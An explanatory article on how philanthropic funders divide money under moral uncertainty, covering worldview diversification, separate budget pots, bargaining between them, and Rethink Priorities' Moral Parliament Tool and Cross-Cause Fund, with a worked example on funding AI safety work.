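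Diversifying also has practical benefits. A funder whose staff already know several fields can change direction quickly if its best guess changes, which Karnofsky calls option value. It can also advise donors who share its general outlook but disagree with it about, say, animals. And it gets a better test of its judgement, because long shots in ten causes should produce at least one success, whereas a long shot in one cause may fail even if the reasoning behind it was good. Little of this applies to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Karnofsky doesn't think such donors should diversify.

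### Separate pots

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy set out a tentative plan to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own worldview and standard for grants. A long-termist grant would have to beat the last grant that the long-termist bucket would otherwise make, but Open Philanthropy would not need to compare it with a grant to help chickens.

One reason for giving up a single standard was that the answer depended on the unit of measurement. A funder might think it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and that it counts for nothing. If she measures in human lives improved, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and chickens get nearly all the money because they are so cheap to help. If she keeps the same credences but measures in chicken lives improved, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average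 is astronomical and humans get the money.

A single standard could also make a funder turn down extraordinary opportunities. Open Philanthropy imagined a funder who believes a dollar spent on hen campaigns does as much good as improving 5 years of human life, while the best ordinary human-focused charities need $500 to improve one year. She then gets a chance to improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. At 2 years per dollar, this is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual human-focused grant, but still less cost-effective than the hen campaigns. She would fund it if she had a separate budget for human-focused work.

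Open Philanthropy expected to put at least half of its capital into long-termist pots and about 10% into "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't rest on exotic or speculative reasoning. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research, largely for practical reasons such as building expertise and attracting other donors.

Each worldview's share would depend on more than its credence. A worldview with 20% credence might deserve extra money if, assuming it was correct, its opportunities would be 1,000 times better than its rival's. Shares could also depend on deals between pots. For example, the long-termist pot could get more if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be above some level, and the near-termist pots could get more if it fell below another. Open Philanthropy also considered enforcing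 deals that would have been made between the pots before anyone knew where the best opportunities lay. It thought these deals would favour long-termist work, because advanced AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to influence the long-run future.

These pots are too broad to settle a choice between kinds of AI work. Open Philanthropy suspected that it could judge all longtermist grants by one measure, their effect on the odds that civilisation reaches an enlightened and robust state. It regarded preventing a vast future full of suffering as a much narrower target than preventing extinction. The invented funder's total longtermist and suffering-focused worldviews would therefore probably share a pot, although alignment research scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second.

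### What Coefficient Giving does now

Coefficient Giving's current explanation of the method, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. None of them centres on digital minds or on preventing extreme suffering. The organisation divides money mainly by how credible it finds each worldview, and says it has no precise formula. Its main reason is that moral views may have no shared scale, a position it admits is controversial. It accepts that the resulting budget won't maximise impact by any single standard. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, says that the internal logic of a cause can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder may not be ready to go all in on it.

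In practice, Coefficient Giving combines separate budgets with common standards. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it tries to make the last dollar do equal good within cause areas and sometimes across them, though it still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, and *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. If the two totals cover the same grants, roughly three fifths went to everything else. That fits the 2018 plan to spend at least half on the long term, although some of that money may have had other aims.

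Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger's explanation is that more capable AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so money and talent became the main bottlenecks, and the team invited proposals on a list of research topics. His letter doesn't mention any change in moral views as a reason for the rise. Within AI, Coefficient Giving funds a range of work that seems useful in many different futures.

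A worldview's share can change a lot while the funder's credences stay the same. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside a little over 10% of its expected 2026 giving for programmes chosen by the charity evaluator GiveWell (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). This was close to the old figure for straightforward charity. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off surge that would have raised GiveWell's share to about 40% if the rest of the year's plans had stayed the same.

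The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money to arrive in the next few years, which makes it better to spend now, while saving a life costs less, and to help charities grow in time to use the new funds. It halved its bar for global health and wellbeing grants, so a dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extends the faster spending to that whole portfolio and says that the expected money may never come.

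Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether worldview diversification gave them an additional reason to support GiveWell. Berger thinks it gave them a modest one, because GiveWell's grants are safer and rest on better evidence than most of Coefficient Giving's own. Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for those benefits.

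### Proportional budgets in the example

In the invented example, the budget is split in the same proportions as the votes before any deals, with 55% going to alignment research (A), 25% to work against worst-case suffering (S) and 20% to digital-minds welfare work (W). The pause campaign (P) gets nothing, although it ranks second or third under every worldview.

Under the simplifying assumption that returns don't diminish, an option that gets half the money earns half the score it would earn with all of it. The budget then scores the same under each worldview as a lottery whose odds match the budget shares, but dividing the budget guarantees some funding for what each worldview favors.

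### Sempere's objection

Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that fixed budgets for separate causes make a funder's choices inconsistent. Call the good done in one cause "greens" and the good done in the other "reds". In the first year, the funder spends one sum on 10 greens instead of the 2 reds it could have bought, and another sum on 3 reds instead of the 5 greens it could have bought. She is acting as if a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

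The next year, the green projects are worse and the red ones better, but the budgets stay the same. Suppose the amount she spent on 3 reds in the first year would now buy either 4 greens or 4 reds, and she spends that amount on greens. She is acting as if a green is worth at least one red, though her views haven't changed. If she had moved that amount from red to green in the first year and from green to red in the second, she would have lost 3 reds and gained 5 greens, then lost 4 greens and gained 4 reds, ending up with one more of each. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

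Fixed annual budgets are part of the problem. Even a funder with one worldview would waste money if she had to spend the same amount every year, however good the opportunities were. Letting each pot save for a better year would help. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed this, although it also favoured stable annual budgets so that specialist staff could plan. But saving can't help when several pots would gain by jointly funding something that none would choose alone.

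The pause campaign is an example. Suppose the four worldviews agree to give 37% of the budget to A, 50% to P and 13% to S.

| Worldview | Score with separate pots | Score after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Total longtermist | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Suffering-focused | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Digital-minds-inclusive | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| Present-people | 5.75 | 5.83 |

All four worldviews do better if the total longtermist moves 18 percentage points of the budget from A to P, the suffering-focused view moves 12 from S to P, and the digital-minds-inclusive view moves its entire 20 from W to P. The present-people view keeps its allocation unchanged. None of the three would move its money alone. The digital-minds-inclusive view, for instance, loses 0.8 points by dropping W, but gains 1.08 from the longtermist's move and 0.12 from the suffering-focused view's. As in other bargains, nobody has to compare points across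 worldviews.

Two of the worldviews gain only slightly from the trade. If the suffering-focused view scored P at 4.5 instead of 5, the new budget would be worth only 3.55 to it, and the trade would leave that view worse off. Real scores for AI projects are unlikely to be accurate to half a point. Diminishing returns would also change the figures. If a pause campaign could use only 10% of the budget, a fifth of the trade could still go ahead, and each worldview would get a fifth of the gain. Diminishing returns might make a small trade more attractive, since the first money for an unfunded campaign may do more than the last money for alignment research.

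This is one of the deals that leave every worldview better off. The Nash bargaining formula, with the separate pots as its disagreement point, would give 47% to P, 38% to A and 15% to S. It produced the same mixture when the disagreement point was a lottery, because without diminishing returns a 20% share of the money is worth the same to each worldview as a 20% chance of all of it.

### Letting the pots trade

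Several philosophers have built trading into the theory. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, models each moral theory as a person who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to its credence. These owners can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another, and the decision-maker should carry out their combined choices. If a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours climate charities, and there is nothing to trade, she gives 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to climate.

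Owners can trade time as well as money. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. The world most needs her to do climate research under one theory and to donate to global health under the other. The global health owner can trade some of its share of Kathleen's working hours for some of the climate owner's money. Kathleen might then spend more of her career on climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, and donate only to global health.

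Lloyd argues that ownership is fairer than some versions of Nash bargaining. Suppose the health theory in the 60/40 case is averse to risk, and a lottery decides who gets the whole budget if talks break down. Its delegate would accept a smaller share to avoid the lottery, and in Lloyd's example global health ends up with only about half the money. If each side owns its share, both spend their own money when talks break down, so health keeps its 60%. Lloyd also replaces the Nash formula with a rule that can handle theories that don't follow expected utility theory.

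Lloyd says earlier versions of some of these ideas appeared in Karnofsky's posts and in a 2022 post by the philosopher Michael Plant. Lloyd and Plant later worked with Kaczmarek on the bargaining account in which each theory spends its own share if the theories reach no agreement. They call it Moral Marketplace Theory and use the Nash formula to choose between possible trades.

Their case for trade includes an example in which separate pots achieve nothing. Jane divides her credence evenly between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment so that more happy people exist, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception so that fewer people do. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The result scores 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. If Jane gives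 each theory a pot with half the money and spends it on that theory's favourite cause, both scores are 0. If a trade between the theories puts all the money into nets, both scores are 3. Funders of AI work could face the same problem if one pot funded work to speed up a technology and another funded work to slow it down.

Sempere accepts that trade would fix the inconsistency but considers it a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's negotiating position and stubbornness. Sempere would rather have the funder decide how much she values outcomes in one area relative to another, then allocate money so that the last dollar does equal good in every area. Sempere says nobody can do this yet. Estimates are fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animal welfare and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. Sempere thinks a foundation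 with tens of billions of dollars could improve them for less than $10 million.

Better estimates would help a funder find good trades between the pots. But they wouldn't resolve whether to use humans or chickens as the unit of value, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for having separate pots. The complaint about stubbornness is also weaker against an imaginary negotiation, because a fixed formula can settle the terms. Those terms still depend on the disagreement point, though giving each worldview its own share of the money is a more natural choice than most.

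Loans between pots are riskier than immediate swaps. Suppose the managers of an AI-risk pot grow more alarmed every year, and each year borrow from the farm-animal pot, promising to repay when the danger has passed. If their worldview is mistaken, they may never repay, and the farm-animal pot will have lost money to a mistake that separate budgets were supposed to protect it from. The lenders could ask for repayment by a fixed date, or make each loan depend on predictions that both sides can check.

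## What did a simulated parliament do with AI projects?

In 2024, Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets anyone simulate a moral parliament. The user picks charitable projects, fills the seats with delegates for different worldviews, and chooses an aggregation method. The tool then calculates how the parliament would divide a budget. Users can run the same parliament through eight methods to see how much the choice of method matters.

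### From a worldview to a score

The invented funder simply wrote down a score for each option. The tool builds its scores out of smaller judgements. Each worldview has settings for five things:

- who benefits (humans, mammals and birds, fish, or invertebrates)
- whether they are alive now, will exist soon or will exist later
- whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones
- what makes an outcome valuable, such as pleasure, flourishing or justice
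- how much risk is acceptable

Every setting except risk is a set of weights between 0 and 1. The tool's Kantian worldview gives humans a weight of 1 and other animals 0, counts justice but not pleasure or pain, puts avoiding harm well above doing good, and is strongly risk-averse. A follower of Jeremy Bentham counts only pleasure and pain, so animals matter to the extent that they can feel them. The beneficiaries do not include digital minds, so none of the standard worldviews can value an AI system for its own sake.

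The 19 projects are invented too. Each has a profile showing what share of its benefits goes to each kind of beneficiary, each period and so on. Each also has a scale, which is the value it would probably create if it succeeded, as judged by someone who cared fully about everything it did. To score a project under a worldview, the tool multiplies each share by the worldview's matching weight, adds up the results within each category, then multiplies the category totals together and by the scale.

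Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, with 90% of its benefits going to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Within each group, 20% of the benefits go to those alive now and 80% to those in the future. Under a worldview that gives all of them full weight, the project scores 1,000. Under one that counts only humans alive now, it scores 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 180.

Multiplying the categories can give the wrong score when they are linked. Suppose half of a project's benefits go to humans alive now and half to animals in the future. The project should score 0 under a worldview that values only future humans. The tool would give it a quarter of its scale, because it multiplies the half that goes to humans by the half that goes to the future. The user can avoid this by entering the project as two separate effects.

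The simulation represents a project's risk as a list of possible results. For example, it might have a high chance of achieving nothing, a small chance of doing far more good than expected, and a small chance of backfiring. A risk-averse worldview gives the bad results extra weight.

Under Total Welfarist Consequentialism, which counts everyone's welfare whether they live now or later, Rethink Priorities' online version gives 137 to a project called Lawyers for Chickens, 113 to Pandemics No More and 54 to a tuberculosis project. A longtermist who expects trillions of future people would value preventing pandemics at much more than twice the value of treating tuberculosis. She would probably blame the project settings for the low ratio, since the worldview already counts future people.

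### The Cassandra Fund

One of the invented projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. It is the tool's closest match to the funder's pause campaign. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of a project to improve the lives of farmed shrimp. Under most worldviews, it still doesn't rank highly. It comes sixth under total utilitarianism and first under no worldview. In a parliament with the same number of delegates for each worldview, it does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

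Rethink Priorities then raised the fund's scale tenfold. Many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still did not. Approval voting ignores how strongly a worldview approves of a project, so a larger scale helps only if it leads more worldviews to approve.

Changing one project's scale can change the Nash bargaining result because it changes how that project compares with the others within each worldview. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by the same number has no such effect, so inflating a worldview's stakes can't help it win under that method. In the funder's table, multiplying the scores for alignment research (A) by ten makes it win under MEC, with 55 against 5.85 for the pause campaign (P). The Nash formula, with gains measured from each worldview's least favoured option, had put everything on P. It now gives about 55%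 to A, 27% to digital-minds welfare work (W), the rest to work against worst-case suffering (S), and nothing to P.

Person-affecting consequentialism's valuation doesn't change when the future is larger or happier, because in the tool this view counts only individuals who already exist. To get this result, the user has to lower the share of benefits going to those alive now when raising the scale. Suppose the fund has a scale of 1,000, with 10% of the benefits going to those alive now. If the future is ten times as valuable, the 900 units for future individuals become 9,000, while those alive now still get 100, so their share falls to about 1%. Leaving the share at 10% would wrongly credit them with a gain.

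A tenfold change is small compared with the disagreement about what the scale should be. The right scale depends on how long the future will last, how many individuals it will contain, how well they will live, and whether a campaign that averts a catastrophe should get credit for the whole future afterwards or only part of it. Rethink Priorities dealt with this by choosing default scales that made each worldview rank the projects in an intuitive order. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but it means the fund's poor result at the default scale is no evidence against real campaigns for AI safety laws.

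The chance of backfiring also matters. If the Cassandra Fund has no downside and a 10% chance of success, about half of the worldviews rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. People who disagree about a pause campaign often disagree about its chance of backfiring, for example about whether slowing the most careful developers would give the lead to careless ones. Changing a project's settings can also produce absurd results. With a large enough scale, a charity called Artists without Borders ranks first under every worldview except negative utilitarianism.

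### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It based the seats on a 2019 survey that asked members which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarianism, 12% another form of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology (views based on duties and rights), and 9.5% something else. Among the utilitarians, 25% leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values avoiding suffering but not gaining pleasure, and 58% towards classical utilitarianism, which weighs pleasure and pain equally.

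Utilitarians of various kinds therefore received two thirds of the seats. A quarter of those went to negative utilitarians, who held about 17% of the parliament, compared with the 25% that the invented funder gives her suffering-focused view. The two largest parties held total views that value present and future individuals equally. Short-termist, person-affecting and risk-averse forms of consequentialism got fewer seats. The remaining third of the seats went to views further from utilitarianism, including a large group for egalitarianism.

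The survey recorded the view each person favoured most, not how unsure they were about it. The large egalitarian party was meant to represent members who focus mainly on the treatment of animals, but someone can put animals first for utilitarian reasons. The parliament is therefore better understood as a plausible mixture of views than as a measurement of what effective altruists believe.

The delegates had nine projects to choose from. Three helped people in need: treating tuberculosis, giving cash directly, and promoting the just treatment of humans. Three helped animals: legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare, and a project called Happier Animals Now. The last three were meant to reduce catastrophic risks: the Cassandra Fund, a pandemic project and an AI project.

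| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Mostly catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | All three areas, with surprisingly little for standard global health work |
| Proportional budgets | The widest spread, across projects and areas |
| Nash bargaining | Much the same as proportional budgets |

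The AI project is one of two winners under MEC and gets nothing under ranked-choice voting, although the delegates and their beliefs are the same. It does well under MEC because its stakes are very large on some worldviews. Shrimp welfare does well under MEC for the same reason, but it also ranks high on many worldviews, so it wins under ranked-choice voting too.

Some of the differences come from how the tool applies the methods. Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the least popular project and transfers its votes to each delegate's next choice. Delegates vote for single projects, so one project always gets all the money. Under the other methods, they choose between ways of dividing the budget. MEC would normally fund only one project too, but these runs assumed diminishing returns, which made a split worthwhile. Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern is the same without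 that assumption.

Nash bargaining and proportional budgets gave similar results here, whereas in the funder's example bargaining moved a lot of money to P. The results were probably similar because few of the nine projects were compromises between worldviews. If each worldview places most of its value on different projects, bargaining leaves the shares roughly unchanged. Real AI projects might include more compromises, since some policy work and research could serve several aims at once.

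In *AMA*, a public question session in August 2024, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues discussed how working on the tools had affected their views. Hayley Clatterbuck, one of the tool's creators, was struck by how much the aggregation method mattered. She thinks the choice of method depends on what kind of community people want to be and whether democratic ideals should govern its decisions. That makes sense for a group whose members have to live with the result. It is less helpful to a single donor torn between worldviews, because she has no obligation to weigh them democratically.

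### One set of beliefs, three favourite causes

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, tested the same sensitivity more widely in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025). He ran the tool with equal credence in every moral theory it contains, then without Nietzscheanism, then with only the consequentialist theories, and then with more credence in popular theories. Every run included three projects each from global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

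Even with the moral and factual beliefs held fixed, each of the three areas got at least 75% of the money under some method, and in some cases nearly all of it. The size of the disagreement depends partly on how evenly a person spreads her credence. If she were certain of one worldview, most of the methods would follow it. These runs gave equal credence to every theory, and few people are that undecided, so the runs probably exaggerate the disagreement for a typical donor. The methods still disagreed in the survey-based parliament, which is a fairer test in this respect because two thirds of its delegates were utilitarians.

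Davis then added a tenth project, aimed at reducing the cruellest methods of pest control. In the consequentialist runs, this changed the division of money substantially under the Borda rule and slightly under other methods. Some money could move among the original nine projects, not just from them to the new one.

In the funder's example, Borda gives P 1.75 points and A 1.65. Suppose she adds a second alignment programme that every worldview ranks just below A. A now beats one more option on every worldview, so it rises to 2.65. P gains a point only from the suffering-focused and digital-minds-inclusive delegates, who rank both alignment programmes last, so it rises to 2.20. A now wins because the funder listed a project she should never fund. With real AI projects, someone has to decide whether two similar research programmes count as one option or two, and under Borda that decision can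 determine the winner.

### How much doubt is justified?

Davis concludes that nobody should be highly confident that preventing catastrophes, helping animals or fighting poverty is the best cause. He bases this partly on the tool and partly on his view that the philosophical evidence behind such rankings is weak.

Part of Davis's case is that philosophers usually agree about a theory's strengths and weaknesses but disagree about how much each one matters. One person rejects expected value because it leads to fanaticism, while another accepts the fanaticism because the theory is otherwise attractive. Davis points to a table in which Nick Beckstead compared five views about creating new people across twelve test cases. Every view had trouble with at least one case. Beckstead favoured the view with the fewest problems, but acknowledged that the marks were his own judgements and that other cases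 might have given a different result.

Davis also considers how such a debate would look to an outsider. His example is a field with ten rival theories of how life began, decades of disagreement about methods, little prospect of decisive evidence, and scientists whose careers depend on the theories they started with. He thinks an outsider should have a credence of about 0.1 in any one theory, and certainly no more than 0.5, and that even an expert shouldn't go much above 0.2. The comparison with long-running disputes in ethics is fair, but the numbers depend on treating the theories as distinct rivals. Many moral theories overlap, and a funder can be much more confident that an AI catastrophe would be terrible than that any one theory correctly explains why.

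The methods for combining theories are even less settled, because philosophers have studied them in detail only since about 2000. Davis considers a good argument for MEC weaker evidence than a single randomised trial in social science, which effective altruists would not usually trust until other studies had confirmed it. The methods leave other details open besides the threshold for approval voting. In a bargain, for instance, someone has to decide whether to treat a theory that demands all the money as a tough negotiator or exclude it from the parliament.

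Fanaticism under MEC can even arise between two versions of the same theory. Davis imagines someone with 10% credence in ordinary contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and 0.1% credence in a version that gives the same verdicts but has 100,000 times the stakes. Under MEC, the high-stakes version has 1,000 times as much influence as the ordinary one.

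One objection is that effective altruists are mostly consequentialists and should follow consequentialism wherever it leads. Davis's runs are a good answer to this, because the methods disagreed even when every delegate was a consequentialist. Another objection is that morality may have no objective answers, in which case a person who is sure of her own values isn't making a mistake. Davis replies that this removes the doubt entirely only for someone who thinks any values are as good as any others, and that being sceptical about moral facts doesn't settle how to decide under risk. The objection is still somewhat persuasive for an individual donor who has thought hard about suffering and knows what she values, but less so for a foundation whose staff and donors disagree.

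The *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), prompted by Davis's essay, asked whether people can rationally prioritise causes without engaging deeply with philosophy. Some respondents argued that busy people can defer to experts. Others replied that experts disagree and may not share the donor's basic values, and that deciding whom to trust is itself a philosophical question. One respondent suggested starting from a simple goal, such as fewer children dying, and choosing the best means to it. This works well for choosing between projects within a cause. A funder whose only goal is to prevent an AI system from escaping human control can compare two research teams without a theory of value, but she can't use that goal to decide whether to fund either team or to study the welfare of AI systems instead.

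In *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, Davis accepts that comparisons within a cause are often easy. Of two charities that distribute malaria nets, for example, he says the more efficient one is still the better choice. He also rules out paying for rich students to see art when the same money could save lives, because no plausible theory recommends it.

The most serious objection seems to be that a funder can act without being confident. A doctor may give the treatment most likely to work even if that chance is only 40%. Similarly, a funder can doubt that alignment research is the best use of her money and still find that it has the highest expected value. Davis would reply that this uses MEC, one of the methods in dispute. But his own preference for spreading money across causes needs a method too. He says his doubts count in favour of diversifying, and leaves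 a full defence for elsewhere.

Averaging over the methods doesn't avoid the problem. In the funder's example, the favourite-theory rule, the favourite-option rule and ranked-choice voting all choose A. MEC, Borda, approval voting with a threshold of 5, and Nash bargaining measured from the worst options choose P. If the money must go to one option, maximin, another method in the tool, also chooses P, because the lowest score any worldview gives P is 4 and every other option gets a 0 from at least one. Five methods choose P and three choose A, but the funder could reverse that by leaving out a few methods or counting more variants of the others. Davis's argument is therefore stronger against certainty about the best cause than for any particular division of the money.

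### What the tool leaves out

Rethink Priorities reports that its team spent many hours on the worldviews' settings and struggled to agree, because most worldviews and projects could plausibly be represented in several ways. Deontology fits the format especially badly. A deontologist may care whether an act is permissible rather than how much value it produces, and might refuse deals that a consequentialist delegate would accept. The tool's Kantian can give a risky project a low score, but an actual Kantian might say that nobody may impose the risk at all. Some people object to building dangerous AI systems on these grounds, and a low score misrepresents their objection.

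In 2025, the team released a version that lets users add projects and worldviews by editing a spreadsheet. Users can also replace the scoring categories, but not the aggregation methods. A funder of AI work could add digital minds to the list of beneficiaries and enter her own four options. The team's work on combining moral views also informs the Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in 2026.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, adapts the tool for decisions such as how a local government should spend money on COVID-19. Members of the public supply the moral views and experts judge what each project would achieve, so that a person's mistaken beliefs about vaccines don't distort the influence of her values. These roles would be harder to separate for AI projects, because experts disagree about whether a pause in AI development would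 help and whether an AI system can suffer.

The healthcare version also simplifies the projects in ways that would matter more for AI. It gives every project in its examples the same scale, so that only moral disagreements affect the results. It leaves out attitudes to risk because few of the healthcare projects could fail badly or backfire. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that these attitudes matter most when projects have very different risks. A funder comparing a pause campaign with research on AI welfare would need to include attitudes to risk.

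## How does a cross-cause model score AI work against other causes?

The Moral Parliament Tool divides money among hypothetical projects. To compare real ones, a funder also needs estimates of what each would achieve, in units that apply to malaria nets, hen campaigns and AI safety. Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause model for this purpose in 2023, as a research tool. Its successor, launched in May 2026, guides real donations.

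### The 2023 model

The 2023 model compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the good that an extra $1,000 would do. The unit was the disability-adjusted life year, a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For each uncertain quantity, such as the yearly risk of extinction, the user entered a range of possible values and how likely each was. The model drew a value from each range, calculated a result, and repeated this 150,000 times.

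The model also simulated whether a project succeeds or fails. Suppose a project would do 100 units of good but has a 30% chance of failing. A simpler model would count 70 units in every run. This one counted 100 units in about 70% of runs and zero in the rest. The average is the same, but a cautious donor can see how likely her money is to be wasted.

For an existential-risk project, each run of the simulation determined whether a catastrophe happened in the next few decades and whether the project made a difference. Usually it didn't, because no catastrophe happened or one happened despite the project. In some runs, the project prevented extinction, and the model credited it with all the years of human life that followed. In others, it backfired and caused an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. By default, Rethink Priorities gave AI projects a nontrivial chance of backfiring.

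The size of the credit depended mostly on how long humanity would last and how fast it would spread through space. By default, the model counted only the next 1,000 years and kept everyone on Earth, but users could extend the period. Humanity would then settle a growing sphere of space, and doubling the speed of expansion would make the sphere's volume eight times as large at any given date. Even a tiny chance of fast expansion could therefore dominate the average. When users allowed a long future, a project's estimated value swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilized only after billions of runs.

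The model also drew each quantity independently of the others, which could give a project's expected value the wrong sign. Suppose a project prevents extinction in 2% of runs and causes it in 1.5%, and the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000. If the project's effect is unrelated to the future's value, the project is worth about +2.5 on average. If every backfire happens in a run where the future is worth 1,000, the average is about −5. Rethink Priorities didn't know of any such correlation, but warned that one could reverse the model's comparisons.

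The model could not score many kinds of AI work. It valued existential-risk projects only by the years of human life they added, so it could not credit work to improve how institutions make decisions or to widen the range of beings people care about. Its separate research module covered only research that improved global health or animal projects. In the invented example, the funder could have entered alignment research (A) and perhaps the pause campaign (P), but not digital-minds welfare work (W) or most work against worst-case suffering (S). Rethink Priorities itself called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

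### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities opened the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds. Two work on global health, three on animal welfare and three on catastrophic risks. The catastrophic risk funds are Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and two funds run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, one on nuclear weapons policy and one on AI. The split among the eight comes from a new cross-cause model. Anyone can run a version of it through the Donor Compass, a short quiz that turns a person's moral views and attitudes to risk into a recommended split. An advanced mode shows all the inputs.

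Rethink Priorities argues that comparisons of particular projects across causes are badly neglected. It estimates that they received only 2% of the effort that effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025. The other 98% went to dividing money among broad causes or choosing projects within them.

### From grants to scores

The researchers first simulate what an extra $1 million would achieve in each fund, using units from the fund's own field, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering. They divide the results into six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. They also summarise the results under eight risk profiles, which are rules for turning a spread of possible results into one number. The neutral profile takes the average. Downside Critical multiplies every harmful result by five before averaging, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data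 Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. Suppose a grant has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. It scores 5 − 2 = 3 under the neutral profile and 5 − 10 = −5 under Downside Critical. Other profiles discount the most optimistic results, which matters a great deal for AI work.

Many of the inputs are educated guesses. In a discussion of the fund's first payout, the researcher Laura Duffy explained how Rethink Priorities estimated how many hens a dollar given to cage-free campaigns helps. An outside evaluation gave a range of 2 to 44, and a campaign group's own report gave 2. Duffy raised the group's figure by a factor of 6 to 15, because the report left out the benefit of making companies act sooner. She then cut the result by 70%, because new money probably does less than past money, which left between 3.6 and 9 hens. Weighting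 the two sources equally gave an estimate of 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Duffy called the 70% cut a rough guess. The effects of AI grants are even harder to estimate, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented.

Each worldview then applies its own weights. In Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the formula for one kind of effect is

score = moral weight × Σ (value in period t × factor for period t)

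where Σ means adding up the six periods. The factor for a period is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the worldview counts effects in that period. The example is GiveWell's fund, under a worldview that gives a year of human life a moral weight of 1.

| Period (years from now) | Life-years saved per $1 million | Factor | Value × factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
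| 5–10 | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 | 325 | 0.85 | 276.25 |
| 20–100 | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500+ | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The total is about 12,892, although Rethink Priorities prints 12,895, which seems to be a small error. The fund also reduces illness and raises incomes, and adding those effects brings its score to about 20,024.

The catastrophic-risk funds get far higher scores under this worldview because it gives some weight (10%) to everything after 500 years, and that period includes an enormous number of future lives. The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰, but the biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and the nuclear fund 1.11 × 10³¹, about ten times as much. This order would surprise a longtermist who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity. It depends on how the researchers divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and on how much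 they think each fund can reduce its share. Rethink Priorities says both are uncertain and small changes in the division can move a large part of the budget. It is also less confident in the split among these three funds than in the rest of the allocation.

### From scores to a budget

The model combines the worldviews through several aggregation methods. Each method splits the whole budget, and the final allocation is an average of these splits, weighted by Rethink Priorities' confidence in each method. The choice of method matters a lot here because the scores differ so much in size. In one walkthrough example, a longtermist worldview with 20% credence determines how $2 million of a $10 million budget is spent under proportional budgets, but how all of it is spent under MEC.

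The invented funder could average methods in the same way. Suppose she divides her confidence evenly between MEC and proportional budgets, and returns don't diminish. MEC gives everything to P. Proportional budgets give 55% to A, 25% to S and 20% to W. The average gives 50% to P, 27.5% to A, 12.5% to S and 10% to W. She now funds all four options, which she wouldn't do under either method alone. She no longer relies entirely on one contested method, but her confidence in each method is another input she can't check. Rethink Priorities recommends placing no more than half of one's confidence in any single method. It prioritizes bargaining methods, partly because they make it harder for one extreme view to dominate the budget.

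The model allocates the money $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that just received money, using an estimate of how quickly that fund runs out of good opportunities. A fund gets nothing more once its multiplier reaches zero.

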